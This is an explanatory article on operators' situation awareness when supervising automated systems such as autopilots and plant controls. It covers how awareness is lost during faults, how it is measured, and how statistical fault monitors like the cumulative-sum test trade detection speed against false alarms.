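# Situation awareness in the supervision of automated systems, and how it is lost during a fault

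## What is situation awareness, and why does safety depend on it?

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening in a changing system, what it means and what will happen next. The term comes from aviation, and an airliner in cruise still illustrates it well. The autopilot holds the altitude and heading that the pilots choose, while the pilots watch the instruments, talk to air traffic control and touch the flight controls only when necessary. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, in which a machine does the continuous work and a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. That person is the operator, who may be a pilot, the driver of a partly automated car, a member of a power plant's control room staff or, more recently, someone who has handed a task to an AI agent.

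Most of the time the operator of an automated system has little to do. A fault is a malfunction in the controlled system, its sensors or the automation itself that makes normal operation unsafe or impossible. If the automation cannot deal with the fault, the operator has to take control, which researchers call a takeover. Pilots who take over need flying skill, but it is of little use until they know what the aircraft is doing. Because the automation already handles most of the conditions its designers foresaw, operators tend to face unusual situations, where a memorised response may be wrong and they have to work out an action from the present state of the system. Operators who have only been watching often lack the knowledge to do that, a condition engineers call being out of the loop.

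### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, proposed the usual definition of situation awareness in 1988 and built a model around it in *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (1995). The definition has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space". Level 2 is understanding what those elements mean for the person's goals. Level 3 is projecting what the elements will do in the near future.

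Suppose a twin-engine airliner is cruising at high altitude. The autopilot is holding the altitude, and the pilots have set the engine power by hand. The left engine slowly starts to lose power. The autopilot raises the nose a little to maintain altitude, and the aircraft slows down. The autopilot also keeps the wings level against the uneven thrust of the two engines, so the cabin feels normal. If nobody acts, the autopilot disconnects at some point as the aircraft keeps slowing, and the aircraft eventually stalls, which means the wings can no longer hold it up.

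One crew might miss the failing engine because both pilots are busy entering a new route, and neither looks at the airspeed or the engine gauges for several minutes. This is a failure of perception. A second crew might read the falling airspeed correctly but misunderstand the cause, attributing it to rough air, which often makes airspeed wander. A third crew might notice the drop and recognise the failing engine, but misjudge what will happen next. They expect the good engine to hold this altitude while they work through the restart checklist. It cannot do so at that height, and they have much less time than they think.

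All three crews end up in the same stall, but each would have needed different help. A warning sound might have saved the first crew. It would have helped the second crew little, because they already had the number but didn't know its cause. The third crew needed an estimate of how long the aircraft could stay where it was.

Endsley distinguishes awareness from the decision that follows it, and both from the result. Each can go wrong on its own. A crew that understands the engine failure perfectly may still choose badly, for instance by staying high to save fuel. It may also choose well and lose the aircraft because no airport is within reach. A crew with no idea that anything is wrong may avoid an accident because a controller happens to order a descent. The outcome alone therefore does not prove whether the operator was aware. This principle is hard to follow in practice when the evidence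 consists of accident reports.

### How often awareness fails, and where

Much of the early case for the concept came from accident reports. In talk slides, Endsley cited two reviews. Hartel, Smith and Prince reviewed 175 military aviation mishaps in 1991 and named poor situation awareness as the leading causal factor. Endsley reviewed accidents at major air carriers between 1989 and 1992 and found that poor situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88% of those associated with human error.

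These high figures need some discounting. The 88% is a share of accidents that investigators had already linked to human error, so it leaves out purely mechanical ones. The reviewers also knew how each flight had ended. Once a crew has flown a working aircraft into trouble, a reviewer can nearly always name something the crew had not noticed or understood. Neither review makes a comparison with uneventful flights, on which pilots presumably also miss readings without consequence. The figures make it plausible that lost awareness is a common step on the way to an accident, but they do not give the probability that a lapse in awareness will lead to one.

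It is more useful for a designer to know which level fails. In 1996, Jones and Endsley sorted aviation incidents by level and found that about 76% of situation awareness errors were errors of perception. By that count, pilots who lost situation awareness had mostly missed some piece of information rather than reasoned badly about what they saw. *Cognitive States Matter*, a 2020 set of design guidelines for smart vehicles, repeats the 76% figure and lists the usual causes of such errors: simple omission, narrowed attention, distraction and high workload.

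"Perception error" is a broader category than it sounds. Endsley's classification puts five things under Level 1: the data were not available, they were hard to detect, the person did not look, the person misread them, or the person forgot them. In the first two, the fault may lie entirely with the equipment. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, applied the same scheme to anonymous reports from German hospital staff, and several of the reports describe data that were unavailable or hard to detect. One patient arrived from a short transfer between rooms with a dangerously low systolic blood pressure of 60, and nobody had seen it fall because that operating room had no portable monitor. In another case, someone had programmed a syringe pump for one anaesthetic drug and loaded it with a different one. The pump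 displayed the name of the programmed drug in small type, and the staff caught the mix-up only because a syringe that should have run out was still going after hours of use.

The hospital figures also differ from the aviation ones. Schulz and colleagues found a situation awareness error in 163 of their 200 cases. Perception errors made up 38% of all cases, comprehension errors 31.5% and projection errors 12%. Comparing these with the 76% from aviation requires counting only the cases that contained an error. Of those, about 47% were perception errors, 39% comprehension errors and 15% projection errors. Perception errors were still the most common, but by a small margin over comprehension errors.

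Some of the gap may be real. An anaesthetist has to infer the state of a body from indirect signs, so understanding may be a larger part of the difficulty there than in a cockpit. Some of the gap is probably noise in the method. Two experts read each report independently, and they agreed in 90% of cases on whether an awareness error had occurred, but on its level in only 67%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for the level, which is moderate. When one error had led to another, the experts recorded only the most basic one. If a nurse had not attached an oxygen sensor and therefore did not realise that the patient was short of oxygen, that counted as a perception error alone. This rule pushes the count towards Level 1, yet perception still had a smaller share than in aviation. It seems safe to say that perception is the most frequent point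 of failure in both fields, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

### Attention, working memory and mental models

In Endsley's 1995 model, trained people miss what is in front of them because of ordinary features of human thought, the first of which is limited attention. A person can look closely at only a few things at a time, and a cockpit or control room holds far more. Operators therefore sample the instruments, glancing at one and then another in an order that depends on their goals and on what they expect to change. They seldom glance at a reading that they do not expect to change. When the workload rises or one problem absorbs them, they sample only a few instruments and can miss a change elsewhere for a long time.

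Working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine information, also limits situation awareness. To understand the falling airspeed, a pilot has to hold it in mind together with the nose angle, the engine readings and the weather, and compare them all with what is normal. Projection takes even more working memory, because the pilot also has to predict how these will change together. Newcomers to a task run out of capacity quickly, so they may read every instrument correctly and still be unable to say what the readings mean together.

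Experienced operators work around this with a mental model, a person's internal account of how a system works. The model is held in long-term memory, so using it takes up little working memory, and it helps at every level of situation awareness. Operators use it to decide where to look, to recognise at once what a familiar pattern of readings means, and to predict what will happen next. For example, if the left engine is failing and the autopilot is holding altitude, the speed must go on falling. A mental model is lasting knowledge of how the aircraft behaves, while situation awareness is knowledge of what it is doing now, which goes out of date within minutes or seconds. An operator with an excellent mental model can therefore still have poor situation awareness if they haven't looked at the instruments recently.

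Wrong mental models also account for some of the worst mistakes. In one of the German cases, a patient arrived in intensive care with syringe pumps of a type that the staff there did not know. The drug, the rate and the reason for giving it were all on display, but the staff misunderstood how the pump worked and gave the patient a large unintended dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. In another case, someone restarted a local anaesthetic meant for the space around the spinal cord and connected it to a vein. Schulz and colleagues distinguish between having no model and having a wrong one, a distinction that applies well beyond hospitals. People who have no model for what they are seeing will probably notice that they are lost and ask, but those with a wrong model think they understand and carry on until some visible harm shows them they are wrong.

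Endsley's list of comprehension errors includes a milder form of the same problem, over-reliance on default values. A nurse preparing a syringe of ketamine for a patient in pain used the concentration usual for sedation, which was fifty times stronger than the one ordered. The order was available the whole time, but the nurse relied on the usual concentration without checking it, and nobody noticed the error until the shift changed.

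### From air combat to control rooms and cars

The first definitions of situation awareness were about military flying, not automation. A table in *A Theory of Situation Assessment*, a chapter on measuring situation awareness, begins with Tolk and Keether, who in 1982 described it as the ability to picture where enemy and friendly aircraft are and will be, along with threats on the surface. McKinnon's 1986 version lists what a military pilot should know: where both sides' aircraft are and what they are doing, what options the pilot's own flight has, what other flights know and intend, and which information is missing.

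Endsley's definition dropped the references to the enemy and the aircraft. It refers to elements, their meaning and the near future, which exist in any system that changes while someone is responsible for it. That generality helped the term spread to other fields. Interest continued in military aviation, and NATO's aerospace research advisory group held a four-day symposium on the subject in Brussels in April 1995. The papers appeared as AGARD's *Situation Awareness* (1996). By November 1995 the audience was wider, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration co-sponsored a conference in Florida. Garland and Endsley (1995) edited its proceedings as *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. Researchers still disagree about how to analyse and measure it. The concept was later applied to driving, and *Cognitive States Matter* applies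 Endsley's three levels to drivers instead of pilots.

McKinnon listed exactly what a pilot had to know. Endsley's wider definition doesn't specify "the elements", so someone has to work out which facts the operator of each new system needs, and two analysts may draw up different lists.

### Stages and degrees of automation

How much an operator has to perceive and work out alone depends on what the machine does, and "automated" is too coarse a word for that. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages that roughly follow the steps a person would go through: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. At each stage the machine can do a little or a lot. For the failing engine, the possibilities might look like this:

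| Stage | A low level of automation | A high level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The display shows every engine reading | The display shows only readings outside their normal range |
| Analysing information | A line on the display shows which way the airspeed is heading | The computer names the failing engine and predicts when the aircraft will stall |
| Selecting an action | The computer lists checklists that might apply | The computer chooses a procedure, which the pilot can veto |
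| Carrying it out | The machine performs each step after the pilot confirms it | The machine shuts down the engine and starts the descent by itself |

The stages are largely independent. A computer may fully diagnose the fault and leave the response to the pilot, or the pilot may diagnose it and start an automatic procedure. The first two stages match the levels of awareness fairly closely, since a machine that acquires and analyses information does part of the operator's perceiving, understanding and projecting. In the last two stages, the machine takes over the decision and the action.

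Degree of automation summarizes how much of this work the machine does and how independently. It rises when the machine does more within a stage, and when automation extends to later stages. It is a ranking and has no unit. Other things being equal, a system that diagnoses the fault and chooses the response has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses it, but not twice as much. Some pairs cannot be ranked. For example, no agreed rule settles whether a machine that completes a diagnosis and stops is more automated than one that makes a sketchy diagnosis and then offers a tentative suggestion. Designers still use the vocabulary. *Designing by Degree* (Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of automation as part of a shared language for people who design teams of humans and machines.

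Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They thought the choice mattered because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Bainbridge (1983) had made that point 17 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and that automation makes both tasks harder. Much of the later argument about monitoring, fading skill and takeover starts from that paper, which dealt mainly with process plants and took some of its examples from the flight deck.

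## Can situation awareness be measured, and does it explain anything?

Researchers usually work out what a system's operators need to know by interviewing experienced operators about their goals and listing the facts each goal requires. They then have to find out which of those facts a busy operator knows. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counted 38 tools for doing this. Most of the evidence concerns a handful of them, and they don't all measure the same thing.

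### Questions with a right answer

Endsley introduced the best-studied tool, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in 1988. The experimenter stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays, asks the operator questions and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues tried the method on 12 air traffic control instructors in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* (1999). One question about the present was "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?" Another, about the future, was whether two named aircraft would be "traffic for each other", meaning they would come close enough to matter.

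An experimenter who asks enough questions can score Endsley's three levels separately. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) did this using a flight simulation in which participants managed fuel tanks. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) To test perception, they might ask whether a certain pump was on. To test comprehension, they might ask whether the level in a tank was rising or falling, which depends on several pumps at once. To test projection, they might ask whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

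SAGAT can show that an operator is wrong without knowing it. However, it only measures what the operator remembers. A controller who has forgotten a call sign but knows exactly where to find it on the screen gets the question wrong. Nobody can freeze a real flight, so the method is largely confined to simulators. Each freeze also captures a single moment, so tracing how awareness returns after a takeover requires freezes at many different delays.

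Sarter and Woods objected in 1995 that the questions may change what they are meant to measure, since a pilot who is asked about fuel learns that fuel matters. None of 11 studies that looked for harm from the freezes found worse performance or higher workload. However, the questions could still redirect people's attention without worsening their performance.

Durso and colleagues had developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the simulation running and the displays on. In the controllers' experiment, a telephone line rang, the controller picked up when ready, and the experimenter read out a question and timed the answer. Controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and about four more to answer. The time to pick up mostly reflects how busy the controller is, and the time to answer reflects how easily the controller can retrieve the information,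 whether from memory or from a familiar place on the screen. Accuracy is less informative with SPAM because the operator can look up most of the answers.

SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where to look. But operators can postpone a question until they are less busy, so it tends to miss the overloaded moments when awareness is probably worst. Six of 15 studies that checked also found that the questions harmed performance or raised workload.

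Endsley compared the two methods in a 2019 review of 243 studies, mainly on sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference the researchers expected, such as one between two displays. SAGAT's sensitivity was 94% in the 64 studies that followed its procedure properly and 85.5% across all 152 SAGAT studies, while SPAM's was 64%. The two methods predicted performance equally well. Endsley was comparing her own method, SAGAT, with a rival. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as the best current practice but notes that its evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's reviews, although many independent teams ran the underlying studies.

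In the controllers' experiment, Durso and colleagues also planted errors in separate scenarios, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly, and the controllers caught only about half of them. Neither SAGAT nor SPAM scores predicted how many errors a controller caught when working alone. Twelve people are too few to rule out a link, and the scores came from different scenarios than the errors. Still, supervisors need awareness largely to notice when something has gone wrong, so a good measure of awareness ought to predict whether they do.

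### Self-ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor published in 1990, asks people to judge their own awareness after a task. They rate ten items, such as how complex the situation was, how much mental capacity they had to spare and how good their information was. The items fall into three groups: the demand that the situation placed on attention (D), the supply of attention the person had available (S) and understanding (U). The overall score is

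SA = U + S − D.

SART is easy to administer and does not interrupt the task, but its questions have no right answers. In the engine example, the crew that never looked at the airspeed would probably have rated its awareness as high, because nothing seemed to be wrong. In most studies that have compared the two, self-ratings do not correlate significantly with answers to factual questions. Endsley concluded in a 2020 review that self-ratings mainly reflect confidence and workload. Confidence differs from situation awareness, but it is still worth measuring, since an operator who feels sure has little reason to check.

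*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much this can matter. In the study, 18 people watched over a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles approached it. In some trials they had only screens, and in others the screens were off and a vest vibrated at a spot that indicated the direction of each approaching vehicle. After each trial they reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, and then filled in SART.

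For the drone, the average SART score was 15.98 with screens alone and 21.52 with the vest alone, so people rated themselves as more aware when they could see nothing. The published averages for the three groups of items show that about 3.3 points of this 5.54-point rise came from lower ratings of demand, 1.9 from higher ratings of understanding and 0.3 from supply. Most of the rise therefore came from people reporting that the situation felt simpler, as one would expect from people who were shown less of it. Taken separately, the differences in demand between the interfaces were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in understanding between the vest alone and the screens alone.

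The vest may really have helped, because it gave the direction of each hazard. Scoring the participants' reports for accuracy would show whether it did, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings and the workload. The ratings of demand also correlated with scores on a standard workload questionnaire, at between 0.55 and 0.90. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles. The SART formula subtracts demand, so part of any such fall in a SART score comes from the formula itself.

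### Eye movements and physiology

Because freezes are impractical in real operations and self-ratings are unreliable, researchers have looked for signs of awareness that a sensor can record continuously. An experimenter with an eye tracker, for example, might measure how often and for how long the pilot looked at the airspeed in the last minute. This can reveal a missed reading while there is still time to act, but not how the pilot interpreted a reading. The second crew in the engine example looked at the falling airspeed and blamed rough air, so their eye movements might not have shown a problem. Heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance are harder to interpret because they also respond to workload and stress, and pupil size responds to light.

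In one of the more thorough attempts, Smith and colleagues had 31 participants fly a 24-minute simulation while sensors recorded their electrical brain activity (EEG), blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The simulation froze 12 times, and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions after each freeze. The researchers then built statistical models to predict the SAGAT-style scores from the recordings.

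Q² measures how well a model predicts the scores. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average score. Combining separate predictions from all six sensors gave a Q² of 0.21 for perception, 0.29 for comprehension, 0.34 for projection and 0.41 for the total. EEG and eye tracking alone reached 0.48 for the total. None of 50 models built on shuffled scores did as well as those built on the real scores, so the recordings contain some information about awareness. A simpler model that pooled all the measurements had a Q² of 0.00 for comprehension.

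The test was easier than the one a working system would face. The researchers withheld a fifth of the data at a time, but every participant also appeared in the data used to build the model, so some of its success may come from telling participants apart. They also averaged each score with those from neighbouring freezes to reduce noise, so a withheld score overlapped with scores the model had already used. A cockpit that adjusted its automation to the pilot's estimated awareness would often adjust it wrongly, and Smith and colleagues themselves doubt that the predictions are good enough yet for real-time use.

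### How well measured awareness predicts performance

If awareness matters for safety, people who score well on these measures should also perform better. Endsley's 2019 review reported an average correlation of about 0.46 between awareness and performance, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) showed that much of this correlation came from how Endsley had selected the results.

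Endsley gave a study full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant, however many others were not. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in this literature. A single test then has a 41% chance of coming out significant. With three tests, which is also the median, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

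Even if awareness were unrelated to performance, a study with ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 40% chance of getting the full score, because one significant result was enough. Endsley's average correlation also left out the non-significant results. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the 46 papers, the average fell to 0.29. They add that the sensitivity scores relied on a similar rule, so the 94% for SAGAT should also be discounted somewhat.

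Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues then ran a full meta-analysis (*The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, 2021) of 678 effects from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between measured awareness and performance was 0.26. Squaring this gives the share of variation in performance associated with measured awareness, about 7%. If both scores are normally distributed, the operator with the higher awareness score will perform better in about 58% of randomly chosen pairs. The plausible range for an individual effect was −0.15 to 0.60, so measured awareness predicts performance fairly well in some settings and is useless or slightly misleading in others. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association with performance.

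There are several reasons why the true link could be stronger than 0.26. The first is noise in the measures. Random error in two scores shrinks the correlation between them by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of awareness score × reliability of performance score).

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. If reliability were 0.5 for the awareness score and 0.7 for the performance score, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.44. These values are only illustrative, but 0.5 is a plausible guess for SAGAT. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency, a common estimate of reliability, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. A curved relation between awareness and performance also lowers the observed correlation, because an ordinary correlation measures only how well a straight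 line fits. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) reports such a curve.

On the other hand, studies leave out disappointing results. In the papers they re-examined for their 2020 critique, Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 comparisons that the original researchers had evidently made but either left out or called non-significant without giving figures. Including them would probably lower the average. It's hard to say which correction is larger.

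The controllers' experiment suggests how a negative correlation could arise. At the end of each run, an expert counted the control actions still needed to move every flight out of the sector, so a low count meant efficient work. Controllers who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer actions left, but those who answered more questions about the present correctly had more. Four controllers who did well on the present and badly on the future had 24 actions left on average, while the two with the opposite pattern had 8.

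A sample of six people proves very little, but the result is plausible because attention is limited, and a controller absorbed in where every aircraft is now may well plan ahead less. If so, a score that adds up all the answers can hide two effects that cancel each other out. Performance is hard to measure too. Durso and colleagues also had the expert grade each controller's work, and the grades hardly agreed with the counts of remaining actions.

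Designers should therefore treat a gain in measured awareness as weak evidence of a gain in safety. If a new display raises SAGAT scores, someone still has to test whether it helps operators handle faults. The choice of measure can matter a great deal in such tests, and is at the centre of a dispute about automation in a nuclear plant simulator.

### Does "lost awareness" explain an accident?

Some critics think the concept itself is a problem, beyond the difficulty of measuring it. John Flach warned in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995) that it invites circular reasoning. An investigator might say that a crew responded wrongly because it had lost situation awareness, then cite the wrong response as evidence of the loss. This explanation only restates the fact that the crew made an error.

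Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that terms such as situation awareness and complacency replace one broad label with another, when an explanation should break behaviour down into things people can observe. They also doubted that any evidence could refute claims made in these terms. Dekker has since warned that "loss of situation awareness" works as an accusation. After a crash, the investigator knows which of several hundred readings mattered, and faults the crew for not knowing it at the time.

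*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) traces this to a habit of treating people as unreliable machine parts whose variability needs to be trained or designed away. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that the same variability keeps systems working. They cite a study of anaesthesia teams who had received a new monitor for heart operations. Before each operation, the teams went through an elaborate routine to reconfigure its screen, because otherwise they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Their awareness depended on this routine, which the designers had not planned for.

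Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the earlier criticisms in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). Their main point was that awareness has a ground truth. For example, an experimenter can compare the altitude a pilot believes the aircraft is at with its actual altitude, without looking at how well the pilot flies. They also argued that awareness, workload and trust are distinct states that call for different remedies. Endsley made the related argument in 2015 that investigators who find that a crew lacked awareness should ask why, and that the answer often lies in the displays or the workload.

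I think the ground-truth reply defeats the charge of circularity wherever someone questioned the operator before the outcome was known.

The accuracy of a pilot's answers during a flight does not determine whether the flight ends well or in a crash. The weak correlation between awareness and performance is awkward for the theory, but it is also evidence that awareness is not just another name for good performance, since the two would then agree far more closely.

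That reply does not help with most accident reports, because nobody measured the crew's awareness during the flight. When reviewers infer lost awareness from the crash itself, Flach's objection stands, and it applies to much of the evidence behind figures such as Endsley's 88%. Investigators can sometimes avoid this circular reasoning with independent evidence. If a voice recording has a pilot reading out the wrong altitude a minute before impact, they can establish the error in awareness without inferring it from the crash.

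The criticism that no evidence could refute the theory is partly right. In Endsley's model, better awareness raises the chance of good performance by an unspecified amount, so a correlation of 0.26 does not contradict it, and neither would 0.10. The meta-analysis does undermine a stronger assumption, common in design work, that anything that improves awareness will improve performance by a useful amount.

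Experiments cannot resolve the worry about blame, because it concerns how people use the concept. Endsley's scheme does not require blaming the operator, since two of its five kinds of perception error involve data that were missing or hard to detect. But the phrase "the pilot lost situation awareness" puts the focus on the pilot. A report is fairer, and more useful to a designer, if it specifies which fact the pilot lacked, whether the display showed it, and why a competent person might have missed it.

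### Awareness in a person or in a whole system

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues argue that situation awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, not to individuals. They call this distributed situation awareness. During an operation, the anaesthetist knows which drugs the patient has had, a pump holds the infusion rate, a monitor shows the blood pressure and the surgeon knows how much longer the work will take. No one person has the full picture or needs it, provided that each piece of information reaches the right person in time.

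To study situation awareness across a whole system, researchers draw a network of the pieces of information in use, link the related ones and mark which person or device holds each. The network can reveal a gap that questioning one operator would miss, such as a fact that two people each assume the other is watching. However, it provides a description more than a score. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few tools that measure awareness at this level, and work on the subject mostly models it instead.

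Endsley answers that displays and pumps hold data, but only people are aware of anything. She already accounts for teams by asking what each member needs to know and which of those needs overlap. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "awareness". The distributed view is a useful correction when a team shares the work, and it directs investigators towards handovers and equipment. It cannot replace the individual view in a takeover, because control passes to a particular person, who cannot use the machine's readings until they have seen and understood them.

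## Why can a computer detect some faults better than a person, and which does it miss?

A computer monitor is software or hardware that continuously checks measurements and raises an alarm, or acts, when they depart from their expected values. It can read all its sensors many times a second, while an operator has to look at one instrument at a time, understand it and decide what to do. This makes the computer faster than any person for some faults. It has this advantage only when a fault affects its measurements in ways its designers provided for.

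### Milliseconds, seconds and minutes

Some of the fastest monitors in common use protect electrical grids. When a tree falls on a power line, the current can jump to many times its normal value. A protective relay measures the current and trips a circuit breaker when it detects a short circuit. A fast relay detects the fault in about one cycle of the alternating current, which is 20 milliseconds on a 50 Hz grid. The breaker takes a few more cycles to interrupt the current, so the whole sequence often takes less than a tenth of a second.

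A person waiting for a light to come on, with a finger already on the button, takes about two tenths of a second to press it. Operators usually have to notice a signal they weren't expecting, work out what it means and choose a response, which takes seconds if the fault is familiar and often minutes if it isn't. Bainbridge used these differences to sort faults by who could handle them. Operators can shut down a process by hand if it can keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the process.

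People also take longer to notice a fault when they have many instruments to watch. An operator who gives each of 100 gauges one second returns to each gauge only every 100 seconds. If a fault starts at a random moment, about 50 seconds pass, on average, before the operator looks at the right gauge. The delay is longer for a gauge that the operator doesn't expect to change. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) put detecting unexpected, infrequent events first in its list of controllers' weaknesses. People also get worse at detecting such events the longer they watch. A computer can read the same 100 gauges 100 times a second, and even a cheap processor can easily handle those 10,000 readings a second.

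### Limit checks and residuals

The simplest monitor is a limit check, which raises an alarm when a reading leaves a fixed range, such as when oil pressure drops below a set value. Limit checks work well for large, sudden faults but badly for quantities that vary widely in normal use, because the range has to be wide enough to include every normal condition.

In flight, the speed of a jet engine's fan might lie anywhere between 30% and 100% of its maximum, depending on the power setting, the altitude and the air temperature. Suppose that it should be 88% in the present conditions and is actually 85%. A limit check finds nothing wrong. A better monitor calculates what the speed should be and looks at the difference, which engineers call a residual:

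residual = measured value − value predicted by a model.

If the prediction is normally accurate to within about one percentage point, a residual of −3 is a strong sign of trouble. The residual stays near zero in a healthy engine, whether idling or at full power, so its alarm limit can be much tighter than the limits on fan speed.

The model might be a set of physical equations, a table of values from test flights, or the assumption that two sensors measuring the same thing should agree. The National Research Council calls comparisons between sensors "integrity checks."

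Residuals are especially useful under automatic control, which can mask a failure by correcting for it. In the earlier example of the failing left engine, the autopilot kept the altitude steady and the wings level, so neither reading revealed the fault. Residuals on the engine's thrust and on the autopilot's commands would both reveal it, the latter because the autopilot would be correcting more than a healthy aircraft needs. Pilots with a good mental model make the same kind of comparison when they notice that an engine is weak for its power setting, but the computer can make it for every measurement at every reading.

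### Adding up weak evidence

Sensors are noisy, so a single reading of a residual may not reveal a small fault. Suppose the fault raises the residual by one standard deviation of the noise. In a healthy system, about one reading in six is that high or higher by chance. But a persistent fault shifts every reading in the same direction, and a computer can accumulate this evidence.

The statistician E. S. Page published the standard method, the cumulative-sum test, in 1954. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, builds it up from a running total, S, which the computer updates after each reading:

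S = max(0, S + x − k).

Here x is the latest residual, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and k is a fixed allowance that the computer subtracts each time. The computer raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h. While the system is healthy, x averages zero, so S tends to fall by k per reading. The reset to zero stops a long healthy period from building up a large negative total, which would delay the detection of a later fault. The best value of k is half the size of the shift the designer wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, k = 0.5, and after the fault S rises by an average of 0.5 per reading.

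For example, if S starts at zero, readings of 0.3, 1.6, 0.2 and 1.9 take it to 0, 1.1, 0.8 and 2.2. None of these readings would stand out on its own.

Bourazas gives a simulated run of 10 healthy samples followed by 10 with a small shift. Every sample stayed within three standard deviations, so a limit check would have missed the fault. The running total crossed its threshold at the third sample after the shift. This was lucky, since a test with these settings would take about 22 samples on average to detect such a shift. The test would also give a false alarm about every 200 samples.

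To choose a threshold, a designer needs to know how long the test takes to detect a fault and how often it gives a false alarm. David Siegmund published an approximation for both in 1985, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) adopts for its simplicity:

average number of readings before an alarm ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where b = h + 1.166 and Δ is the average drift of S per reading, ignoring the resets. With k = 0.5, Δ is −0.5 in a healthy system and +0.5 after a shift of one standard deviation. Suppose the computer takes 100 readings a second and the noise is normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next. With a threshold of 5, b is 6.166. The formula gives about 938 readings between false alarms and 10.3 readings to detect the fault.

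| Threshold | Average time to detect the fault | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| 20 | 0.40 seconds | about 360 days |

A threshold of 5 would be useless in a cockpit, since the alarm would go off several times a minute. Raising it to 20 delays detection by only another 0.3 seconds and makes false alarms more than three million times rarer. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives the general rule that the time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the delay in detecting a fault grows roughly in proportion to it. In a healthy system, S tends to drift downward, so it can reach a high threshold only through a long run of chance readings, and each further step up makes such a run less likely by a similar factor. The delay grows more slowly because S climbs at a steady average rate after a fault.

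In this example, a limit check on single readings does far worse than the cumulative sum. To keep false alarms to one a year, its limit would have to be about 6.2 standard deviations above normal. It would then take about 25 hours on average to detect the fault, compared with 0.4 seconds for the cumulative sum. The limit check is slightly better for large, sudden faults. A jump of ten standard deviations would normally cross the limit at the first reading, whereas S would need about three readings to exceed 20. Engineers often run both tests together.

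Smaller shifts take longer to detect because each reading gives less evidence. For a shift of half a standard deviation, with k reset to match and the same rate of false alarms, the average delay is about 1.5 seconds. That is still much faster than a person could detect it, and many people would not see such a small shift in a noisy line at all.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A large plant or aircraft may have a thousand such monitors. If each gives one false alarm every 360 days, independently of the others, the operator gets one about every 8.7 hours, or roughly a thousand a year. If the plant has one real fault a year, about 99.9% of its alarms are false, and operators who ignored every alarm would nearly always be right. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that operators of large plants need alarms to find the right part of the process quickly, but that too many flashing red lights will confuse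 them.

In theory, raising every threshold from 20 to about 27 would bring the whole plant back to one false alarm a year and increase the average delay only from 0.40 to 0.54 seconds. An operator could then expect about half of the alarms to be real.

Real noise seldom fits the assumptions that well. At 100 readings a second, a gust or a vibration affects many readings in a row, so they aren't independent. Bourazas gives the example of a test that should produce a false alarm every 200 readings, but produces one every 38 when each reading keeps half of the previous one's deviation from normal. The effect is much larger at high thresholds. A rough calculation suggests that the same correlation would cut the time between false alarms at a threshold of 20 from about a year to a few minutes at most.

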